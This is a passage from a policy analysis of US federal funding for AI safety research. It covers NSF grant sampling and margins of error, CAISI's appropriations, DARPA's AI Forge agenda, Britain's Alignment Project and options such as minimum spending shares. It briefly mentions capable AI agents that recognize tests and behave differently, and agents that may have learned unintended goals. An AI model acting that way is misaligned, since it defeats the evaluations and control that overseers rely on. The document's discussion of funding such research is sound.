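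The analysts then drew 100 grants at random from each year, 500 in all, and read the titles and abstracts. They excluded grants that were not about AI and labeled each of the rest with a main purpose, plus a second or third where it seemed to have several. The table breaks down the AI grant money by main purpose.

| Category | What it covered | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and research on how systems fail | About 6% |
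| Interpretability | Understanding how a model reaches its decisions | About 2% |
| Fairness | Reducing harmful bias in models | About 2% |
| Privacy | Training models without exposing personal data | Under 1% in 2018, over 6% in 2022 |
| Capabilities and applications | Making AI better at tasks, or using it in other fields | The remaining 85–90% |

The four trustworthy AI categories together received 10 to 15 percent in most years, with no clear trend. Counting projects that had trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the five-year figure to about 18 percent.

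NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI, of which programs devoted to trustworthy AI received only about $20 million. If the whole foundation, like its computing directorate, put 10 to 15 percent of its AI money into trustworthy AI, the total would be $80 million to $120 million. Most of that money would then have gone to ordinary grants that scientists won in general competitions, which a count of the special programs alone would miss.

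### How precise is the count?

A sample of 100 abstracts a year is enough to roughly estimate the share of AI grants that are on trustworthy AI, but not to show a trend. Suppose 60 of the 100 concern AI and 12 percent of those, about seven grants, are on trustworthy AI. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is then 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 60), or about 8 percentage points, so the true share for that year could be anywhere from 4 to 20 percent.

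Comparing two years is less precise than estimating one, because both figures have a margin of error. The margin of error on the difference is almost 12 percentage points. If the true share had risen from 12 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2022, comparing those two samples would have failed to detect the rise about seven times in eight.

Pooling several years helps a little. The 2019 AI plan, which stressed trustworthiness as the 2016 plan had, came out late in fiscal 2019, so the grants from 2018 and 2019 mostly predate it. Comparing those two years with the following three still gives a margin of error of more than 7 points, so the plan could have raised the share by half without the increase being visible in this count. Detecting a five-point rise four times out of five would take roughly 770 AI grants from each period, which means reading about 1,300 abstracts for each. NSF's database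 holds enough grants to do this.

The five-year average is much more reliable. It is based on about 300 AI grants, so its margin of error is under 4 percentage points. If the measured share were 12 percent, the true share would be between about 8 and 16 percent. All these margins are somewhat too narrow, because grants differ in size and one large award can change a year's share considerably.

The growth in privacy research may also be partly chance. In a sample of 60 AI grants, 1 percent is less than one grant and 6 percent is about four. The analysts saw the rise begin around fiscal 2020, which makes it more believable than a jump between two single years, but they could not explain it. The increase is also hard to reconcile with a flat total, because the other three categories must then have lost about five points combined, unless sampling error hid a real increase in the total.

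The analysts stress that sorting the grants took judgment, and an abstract may leave out aims that appear in the full proposal. But they published how they classified every grant in the sample, so readers can redo the work.

### Trustworthy AI is a wider field than safety

In this study, robustness research includes helping an image classifier handle unfamiliar photographs, and interpretability research includes explaining why software ranked one résumé above another. Both are useful, but researchers in safety and alignment mainly want to know whether a very capable system will pursue the goals its developers intended, and whether people could detect and stop one that did not. Some robustness and interpretability grants are relevant to those questions, but few fairness and privacy grants are.

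Robustness and interpretability together received about 8 percent, or some $64 million a year by the same rough arithmetic. This figure is better read as an upper limit on funding for safety and alignment research than as an estimate of it. The count could also miss some safety research, because a project on training models to follow instructions more faithfully might have gone under capabilities. There were probably few such projects at the time, since the last grants in the sample date from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

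### Since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later years, and the share could have moved either way. Interest in AI safety has grown enormously, and NSF listed trustworthy AI as an aim of its fiscal 2024 budget request. But the foundation is now making far fewer awards of every kind, so the amount of safety research it funds may not have grown even if the share has. Agarwal's *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* cites a warning from Grant Witness, a project that tracks disruptions to federal grants, that the foundation was heading for its worst year in more than half a century.

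The available funding could shrink again next year. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20 percent less than it has now, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

A new count would also have to account for changes in vocabulary. Politically sensitive words have become less common in NIH grant abstracts since 2024, and computer scientists may similarly have stopped using the word "fairness" without changing what they study. Robustness and interpretability are less politically sensitive, and the White House now favors both, so some applicants have a reason to add those words.

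### Safety programs at NSF

NSF's clearest AI safety program is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, in partnership with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It did not state how the partners divided the cost, so the federal government may have paid less than the full $10.9 million.

Most of the 11 projects concern machines that act in the physical world, or the mathematics behind them. Researchers proposed a supervisor that steps in when a robot is about to do something dangerous, stress tests for self-driving cars, and safer learning software for power grids. Only two projects were explicitly about systems that generate text or other content, the kind of AI that now worries most safety researchers, though methods from the other projects may carry over. A Harvard team would look for mathematical guarantees that generative AI stays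 within its intended behavior, in the near and long term. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois would develop ways to check and enforce limits on what such systems produce, partly to align them with human values.

NSF has also funded safety research through its AI research institutes, which are large university centers. One of a group of seven new institutes was devoted entirely to trustworthy AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A later NSF competition, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, offered $16 million to $20 million per institute over four to five years, or about $4 million a year. NSF expected to spend $100 million on five institutes if funds were available.

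The announced totals for the institutes can also include private money. In that competition, the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, planned to pay half the cost of up to two institutes, matching NSF's $20 million.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is the federal body most directly concerned with testing advanced AI. It belongs to NIST, but the part of the 2026 spending law that funds NIST does not mention it.

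The law's text, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's main research account $1,249.2 million. Congress reserved $405.3 million of that for projects individual members requested and barred NIST from moving the money to any other purpose. The remaining $843.9 million covers everything else in the account, including CAISI.

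CAISI's sum appears only in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, the statement provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend much less on the expansion and still comply. The center's full budget may be larger, though, since that sum is only for expansion.

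The law gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee. Agencies normally follow such statements, but Congress can bind them more tightly, as it did for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration by writing the statement's spending tables into the law itself. For NIST's research account, Congress did this only for members' projects, which received about forty times the maximum the statement lists for CAISI.

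In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish CAISI in law, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, within 60 days of enactment. That would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close the center, but the nanotechnology program has its own law and still faced proposed cuts. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to fully fund NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027, including its research on interpretability and testing.

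### What followed the Action Plan's call

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more specific about safety research than strategic plans usually are, stating who should act and how. It recommended that the defense research agency DARPA lead a technology development program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, AI control and resistance to deliberate attack. The White House reasoned that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the technology hard to use where lives are at stake. Breaking Defense reports that the plan also asked the Defense Department to organize AI hackathons with other departments.

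The program now exists as AI Forge. DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI's help, and its three themes come from the plan. In January 2026 the organizers brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. On June 1, DARPA published 15 such problems and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute.

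Much of the resulting agenda would be familiar to AI safety researchers. In *AI Forge* (2026), its guide for universities, DARPA asks for ways to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, not just which features correlate with them. It wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. It also wants secure enclosures for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), designed on the assumption that an agent may have learned goals its operators never intended. Another problem is that capable agents can learn to recognize a test and behave differently in it, so the test poorly predicts their real behavior.

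The purpose differs from that of most safety research, however, because DARPA expects the work to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies, above all the military. Some of the 15 problems are also only loosely about safety, such as how to judge AI-generated science that no human expert can easily check, and how to record where a system's code and data came from. A later audit that counted everything under AI Forge as safety research could repeat the mistakes agencies made with nanotechnology.

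### How large is AI Forge?

AI Forge has no published funding total. DARPA first told universities to expect several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more (*AI Forge Program*, 2026). The first call for proposals capped projects at $1.5 million for 12 months, including salaries and overhead, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the forum that runs the competition. Projects receive computing power in addition to this funding, and the organizers expect a new call about every six months.

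Ten awards a year at the cap would cost $15 million, or about 0.4 percent of what agencies expected to spend on AI research in 2025. DARPA, NSF and the other government sponsors would presumably take this from their existing budgets, since Congress set aside no separate money for the program when it settled fiscal 2026 spending in January, five months before the launch.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities and took them as proof of urgent national demand. But the notice to researchers in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* explains that a response only described a university's abilities, and that each university could send just one, approved by a senior official. The figure therefore shows how many universities were interested and gives little idea of how many research groups could do the work well.

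The rules also limit who can apply. A university may submit only one proposal per call, on one of the problems, however many suitable laboratories it has. The lead researcher must be a U.S. citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. The national laboratories cannot take part. Winners must publish under open licenses, which should help other safety researchers, but the awards last 12 months, which is a short time to hire a postdoctoral researcher and finish anything ambitious.

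By late August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions, no open calls and no active projects. DARPA's page for the program listed no awards in late October. The Action Plan's recommendation had by then produced a research agenda, an organization to run competitions and one solicitation.

The plan is probably the main reason for that. DARPA quotes the plan's recommendation in its guide, drew on conversations with the people who wrote it, and chose the partners it named. This is better evidence of the plan's influence than the 2026 budget request, which came before the plan.

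DARPA also funds related research on its own initiative, so some of this work might have gone ahead anyway. Its CLARA program, for instance, seeks to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning so that engineers can vouch for an AI system's behavior. Proposals were due in April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. CLARA's competitive hackathons are for its own research teams, whereas the Action Plan envisioned events open to outsiders.

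### Adding up the programs

The table gives a rough yearly cost for the programs described above, in millions of dollars. The estimate is generous because it assumes that AI Forge makes ten awards a year, that CAISI gets all of its $10 million, and that the older NSF grants are still running.

| Program | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | 15 | Ten one-year projects at the $1.5 million cap |
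| CAISI | 10 | The most that the explanatory statement names |
| NSF institute for trustworthy AI | 4 | $20 million over five years |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 4 | $10.9 million, assuming three-year grants |
| Total | 33 | |

Federal funding for AI safety research is about 0.8 percent of the roughly $4.1 billion that agencies might have for AI research in fiscal 2026. Counting all of NIST's $55 million for AI research and measurement would raise the share to about 2 percent, though much of that work is on general standards.

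The table leaves out CLARA, classified research and, most importantly, ordinary grants. If robustness and interpretability still receive 8 percent of NSF's AI money, as they did up to 2022, they would get about $71 million a year at the 2025 level, including the two NSF programs in the table. Adding AI Forge and CAISI would bring the total to a little under $100 million, or about 2.3 percent of federal AI research. Including grants from the Defense and Energy departments could raise the total, and counting the NSF grants more strictly would lower it, perhaps by a lot. At its height in 2010, research on the risks of nanotechnology received about twice that share of reported nanotechnology spending.

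## What would bring public money into AI safety research?

Congress could move the most money by requiring agencies to spend a minimum share of their AI budgets on safety. A 10 percent minimum would bring in roughly $320 million a year, though agencies could meet part of it by relabelling work they already fund. An agency that already has money can act much sooner. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched a grant program in July 2025 and has since funded more than 60 projects. The White House called for similar research the same month, but the resulting American program, AI Forge, had apparently made no awards fifteen months later.

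| Route | Who must act | Likely new money |
|---|---|---|
| Better wording in a strategic plan | OSTP, with OMB's agreement on any sum | Perhaps $15 million a year, if it leads to another program like AI Forge |
| A safety line in the AI crosscut | The interagency computing subcommittee and OMB | None directly |
| A 10 percent minimum share | Congress, by law | About $320 million a year |
| Targeted calls for proposals | NSF, DARPA or another agency | $11 million to $36 million a round, judging by two earlier ones |
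| A safety institution with its own budget | Congress, through a spending bill | $10 million to $90 million a year above what CAISI can get now |

### Better wording in the next plan

The White House promised a new AI research plan in July 2025 and had apparently not published it by late October 2026, so officials may still be able to change it. The most useful addition would be an estimate of what the research would cost. The proposal that launched the nanotechnology initiative included one, unlike the strategic plans that followed it, and GAO later asked for at least a rough estimate for nanotechnology safety research.

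An AI plan might commit NSF to funding 20 university groups for three years to study models that behave differently when they recognize a test. That would give appropriators a number to budget for, and anyone could check later whether NSF had funded the groups. Plans seldom include such a number, probably because OMB would have to agree to the spending.

The budget calendar also limits what a new plan can do. The priorities memo for fiscal 2028 is already out. The next one will cover fiscal 2029, which begins less than four months before a new president takes office.

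The best argument for plans is that they make it easier for other people to move money. Program managers often lack the rank to commit their agencies to a new subject, but they can point to a White House document when they propose one. DARPA quotes the Action Plan in its guide to AI Forge. Plans also set definitions, as the 2019 plan did for NITRD's AI accounting. They can also give outsiders a list of projects to grade, as the 2008 strategy for nanotechnology safety did.

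A plan can also make appropriations easier to request and to spend. The lawmakers who asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2027 mentioned its interpretability research. The Action Plan had already recommended such research, so they were asking for something the President nominally supported. When money arrives suddenly, as it did in the 2009 stimulus law, agencies that have already agreed on what research they need can probably spend it faster.

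Officials may mistake naming a subject in a research plan for dealing with it. Nine priority-setting reports did little to raise spending on research into the human side of climate change.

### A safety line in the crosscut

NITRD includes advanced wireless research, such as work on 6G mobile networks, in its communications category, but also publishes a separate table of what ten agencies and offices spend on it. The interagency subcommittee could do the same for safety research within AI. The subcommittee reviews its categories periodically, so this change would probably need only OMB's cooperation and no new law.

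If AI safety research had its own budget line, auditors could check the total spent on it, as they did for nanotechnology safety. But a subject with its own line can still lose its funding, as the wireless figures show (in millions of dollars).

| Advanced wireless research | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | 24.8 | 413.9 | 24.9 |
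| NSF | 136.8 | 158.2 | 47.0 |
| All others | 201.7 | 169.7 | 101.7 |
| Total | 363.3 | 741.8 | 173.6 |

Total funding for wireless research doubled in 2025 because of one large entry at NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Funding at all other agencies combined fell by 3 percent. For 2026 the President proposed cutting wireless research outside NTIA by another 55 percent, compared with 30 percent for all computing research outside NTIA. The proposal would have cut NSF's wireless research by 70 percent. In December 2025, seven months after proposing these cuts, the President issued a memorandum on winning the race to 6G.

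A total for AI safety spending could mislead people in the same way. One large military testing contract might double it while university research shrank. To guard against this, NITRD could publish the projects counted in the total and let GAO or an outside group check a sample.

It would also need a narrower definition than "trustworthy AI". An American agency could adapt the one in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The institute wanted projects on either of two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Most research on résumé software or self-driving cars would not meet that definition.

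### A minimum share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers called in *Science* for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That share is much larger than the 5 percent of the genome institute's grant money that the law reserves for research on ethics, or the 10 percent minimum that Congress considered for nanotechnology safety.

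How much money a minimum share would bring in depends on which total Congress applies it to. Agencies expected to spend $4,191 million on AI research in 2025, but only $2,357 million of that was for research mainly about AI. The table shows three shares of both amounts and of the smaller total the President requested for 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Minimum share | All AI research, 2025 | Research mainly about AI, 2025 | All AI research, 2026 request |
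|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 42 | 24 | 28 |
| 10 percent | 419 | 236 | 282 |
| One third | 1,397 | 786 | 941 |

A 1 percent minimum for safety research would change almost nothing, because agencies may already spend 2.3 percent on it, or a little under $100 million a year.

To raise safety's share of AI research funding to 10 percent, agencies would need to find about $320 million more. If Congress did not raise the total, they would have to cut all other AI research by about 8 percent, which managers could probably do over a few years as old grants ended. Raising the share to a third without a larger total would mean cutting other AI research by almost a third. If Congress instead protected that research by adding new money, the AI total would have to rise from $4.2 billion to about $6.1 billion, with $2.0 billion going to safety. Kovac reported that total federal research funding is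 set to fall in 2027, so most of the money would almost certainly come from other research.

The one-third proposal makes more sense for a company that builds AI models than for the government. NIH accounts for $1,265 million of the federal AI total, and much of that pays for work with medical data. A third of NIH's share would be $422 million a year for AI safety, but the agency has little reason to study whether a general-purpose system will follow its developers' intentions. NIH would probably respond by counting tests of diagnostic software as safety research.

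Congress could avoid this by applying a minimum only to the agencies closest to AI. A 10 percent minimum at NSF, NIST and the Defense and Energy departments would have come to about $245 million in 2025.

Definitions matter as much for a spending minimum as for a line in the crosscut. If the law set a 10 percent minimum for "trustworthy AI", it might not change spending at NSF's computing directorate, which already spent at least that share in most years up to 2022.

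Researchers who already depend on federal AI grants would have good reason to oppose a spending minimum for AI safety, so politically it would be more like the failed nanotechnology proposal than the genome program's share.

### Targeted calls and review criteria

An agency can invite safety proposals without waiting for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NSF run more programs on specific problems in trustworthy AI and expand them until they made up a significant part of its AI budget. It wanted NSF to focus particularly on large general-purpose models such as GPT-4. A cheaper option is a Dear Colleague Letter, in which NSF invites researchers to propose work on a subject.

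The Federation also suggested changing how NSF judges every AI proposal. NSF already asks reviewers to consider a project's "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society. It could add trustworthiness to that criterion, or ask applicants to explain how their projects contribute to it, and tell reviewers to favor the projects that contribute most. If this shifted even 2 percent of NSF's AI money, it would add about $18 million a year to the field, slightly more than AI Forge is likely to spend.

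Applicants may just learn to write a good paragraph about safety, though. Reviewers would have to score a proposal lower for an empty statement, and a reviewer who cares mainly about technical novelty may not bother.

Calls for proposals at least reserve money for the subject, but drawing scientists away from other subjects is expensive, as Myers found at NIH. Practical help may be a cheaper way to attract them. The British institute offered its grant winners cloud computing and advice from its own alignment team, so a mathematician or cognitive scientist new to the field would not have to work out alone which problems matter.

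Calls also end, and nothing obliges NSF to follow its $10.9 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems round with another.

### An institution that can spend

The British government announced the Alignment Project, an international grant program for AI alignment research, with £15 million ($20 million) in funding (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The UK AI Security Institute leads it. By the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, its funding had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first round awarded that money to more than 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). The average grant was about £450,000.

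At the exchange rate Transformer used, the round cost about $36 million, slightly more than all the dedicated American programs cost in a year. The comparison makes Britain look a little better than it should, because the £27 million was a single round and came from sixteen backers, including Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

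Britain could move quickly partly because the institute already had staff and a budget. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people who held senior positions at leading AI companies. British ministers also have more control over spending than an American president does, because a government with a majority in Parliament can normally pass its budget. On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, or about $160 million. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. It said the money was for research, technical standards and testing AI systems, so perhaps only a small part will reach outside scientists.

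The UK AI Security Institute's budget has been more secure than its grants. In March 2026 the institute was still telling researchers on its website that applications to the Alignment Project would probably reopen that summer. It now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on protecting critical systems and preventing the misuse of AI, as Turner reported in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. Researchers deciding whether to move into alignment would want assurance of a second grant after the first, which Britain has not promised so far.

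Company money can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and some of the funded research could find faults in OpenAI's products. The genome program had a similar conflict when its director vetoed a book that the outside ethics advisers had planned. A government could reduce this risk by paying enough itself for a program to survive if one company withdrew.

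### Bills in Congress

The nearest American equivalent, CAISI, has far less money. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the maximum that Congress set for expanding the center in 2026. The six-year total of $120 million would be less than Britain's latest addition to its own institute's funding.

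Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favors a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

Even the larger sum would only be a target. If Congress provided 58 percent of the authorized amount, as it did for NSF under the CHIPS and Science Act, an authorization of $20 million would give the center $11.6 million a year, barely more than it can get now, and one of $100 million would give it $58 million.

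The money would have to come from the bill that also funds the FBI and NASA. The Senate version for fiscal 2027 totals $81.1 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). A full $100 million for CAISI would be about 0.1 percent of that, which is small enough to fit, but negotiators could also drop it without much notice. To protect it, Congress could write the sum into the law's text, as it does for members' own projects, and make it a minimum instead of a maximum.

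Two of the other bills approved that day could help safety researchers indirectly. One would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academics access to computing power and data. The other would require NSF to support training people to build trustworthy AI systems. As Roll Call describes them, none of the bills would reserve money for alignment research.

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and any that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Obernolte is also drafting a broader framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would combine the center and the research resource with rules for the most advanced models and a provision overriding many state AI laws. A small research program might pass as part of a large package, but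 opponents of the state-law provision could block the whole package.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, on October 4, 2026 (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders are building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents and have asked the President's science advisers to study AI risk, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

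None of this seems to come with research money. The study could still matter because one of its three subjects, "model control and accountability", overlaps with safety and alignment research. The same advisory council showed the weakness of the federal computing totals in 2010, so it could reasonably ask agencies what they spend on AI safety and recommend how much they should spend.

The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, after OMB would normally have settled the fiscal 2028 request. But the last two requests reached Congress in the spring, so a recommendation might still be included if the 2028 request is also late. If not, the appropriations subcommittees could use the recommendation when they write their 2028 bills.

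### Objections and replies

**There are too few trained researchers.** If Myers's estimates applied to AI, the extra $320 million from a 10 percent minimum would support nearly 1,000 scientists who already worked on the subject, but only about 250 who had to switch to it. The extra money from a one-third minimum would support about 1,000 who had to switch. A sudden increase would therefore waste a lot of money or go to people who relabeled their old work.

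AI researchers may be easier to attract than Myers's biologists, though, judging by the response to the Energy Department's Genesis call. Many of the methods used in safety research also come from ordinary machine learning. Congress could raise a minimum in steps over several years and put some of the early money into doctoral training, which would limit the waste but delay results.

Agencies will probably relabel some existing work to meet a quota, as some NIH institutes did with AIDS money, but the loss may be tolerable. If there were a 10 percent minimum and agencies mislabelled 18 percent of the money counted toward it, the share GAO found for nanotechnology safety in 2006, about $344 million would still go to safety research, well over three times the present amount. The mislabelled share could be much higher in AI, where the categories overlap more.

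A grant can also have two purposes. Some projects in the Federation of American Scientists' classification make a model both more accurate and easier to interpret, and the analysts had to judge which aim came first. An agency with a safety quota to meet would have a strong incentive to decide that safety came first. Outside readers can catch this if agencies publish their project lists, and an office with its own budget, like the one for AIDS research, could withdraw money from grants misclassified as safety research.

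**Some of the best-known safety research has also made AI more capable.** Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training models on human judgments of their answers, which companies then used to turn language models into popular chatbots. DARPA says it expects AI Forge to speed up the adoption of AI. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might therefore prefer no public funding to funding for research that makes models easier to sell.

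The objection is weaker for work such as measuring whether a model behaves differently during tests, or containing an agent that may have learned the wrong goals. A funder can favor such work but can't always predict where a result will lead. Whether the gain in safety justifies any speedup in AI depends mostly on whether companies would soon find the same improvements anyway. If they would, public research adds little to the pace of AI and may add a good deal to safety.

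**Private spending is much larger than public grants.** OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in AI credits to a single British biosecurity laboratory, more than seven times the value of the Alignment Project's first round. Companies also have a commercial reason to study control, because customers don't want software that ignores instructions.

The Federation of American Scientists replies that industry may have too little incentive to pursue much of the research on trustworthy AI, and that academics can usefully do this work. This argument seems most convincing for independent testing, results that would embarrass a company, and problems that may appear only in much more capable systems. Private spending has not solved the problem so far. Britain's AI Security Institute judged in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof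 exists that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

But small grants are of limited use without access to leading models. An academic with $600,000 can't train one or see inside one that a company keeps private. Britain's institute has priority access to top models, and the National AI Research Resource could supply some of the computing power. A public program that offers only money will probably produce research on older or smaller models, with findings that may not apply to the most advanced ones.

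The next administration may reverse programs that depend on the President's favor. The priorities memo emphasized control of AI systems one year and omitted it the next, and the second Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

However, Congress rejected most of the research cuts proposed for 2026, and it has kept the genome ethics program's legal minimum since 1993. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023 and which is now called the AI Security Institute, has survived at least two changes of prime minister. Both cases suggest that a program lasts longer once it has staff, grantees and a regular place in the budget. A new safety program would be most vulnerable in its first few years, before it had these.
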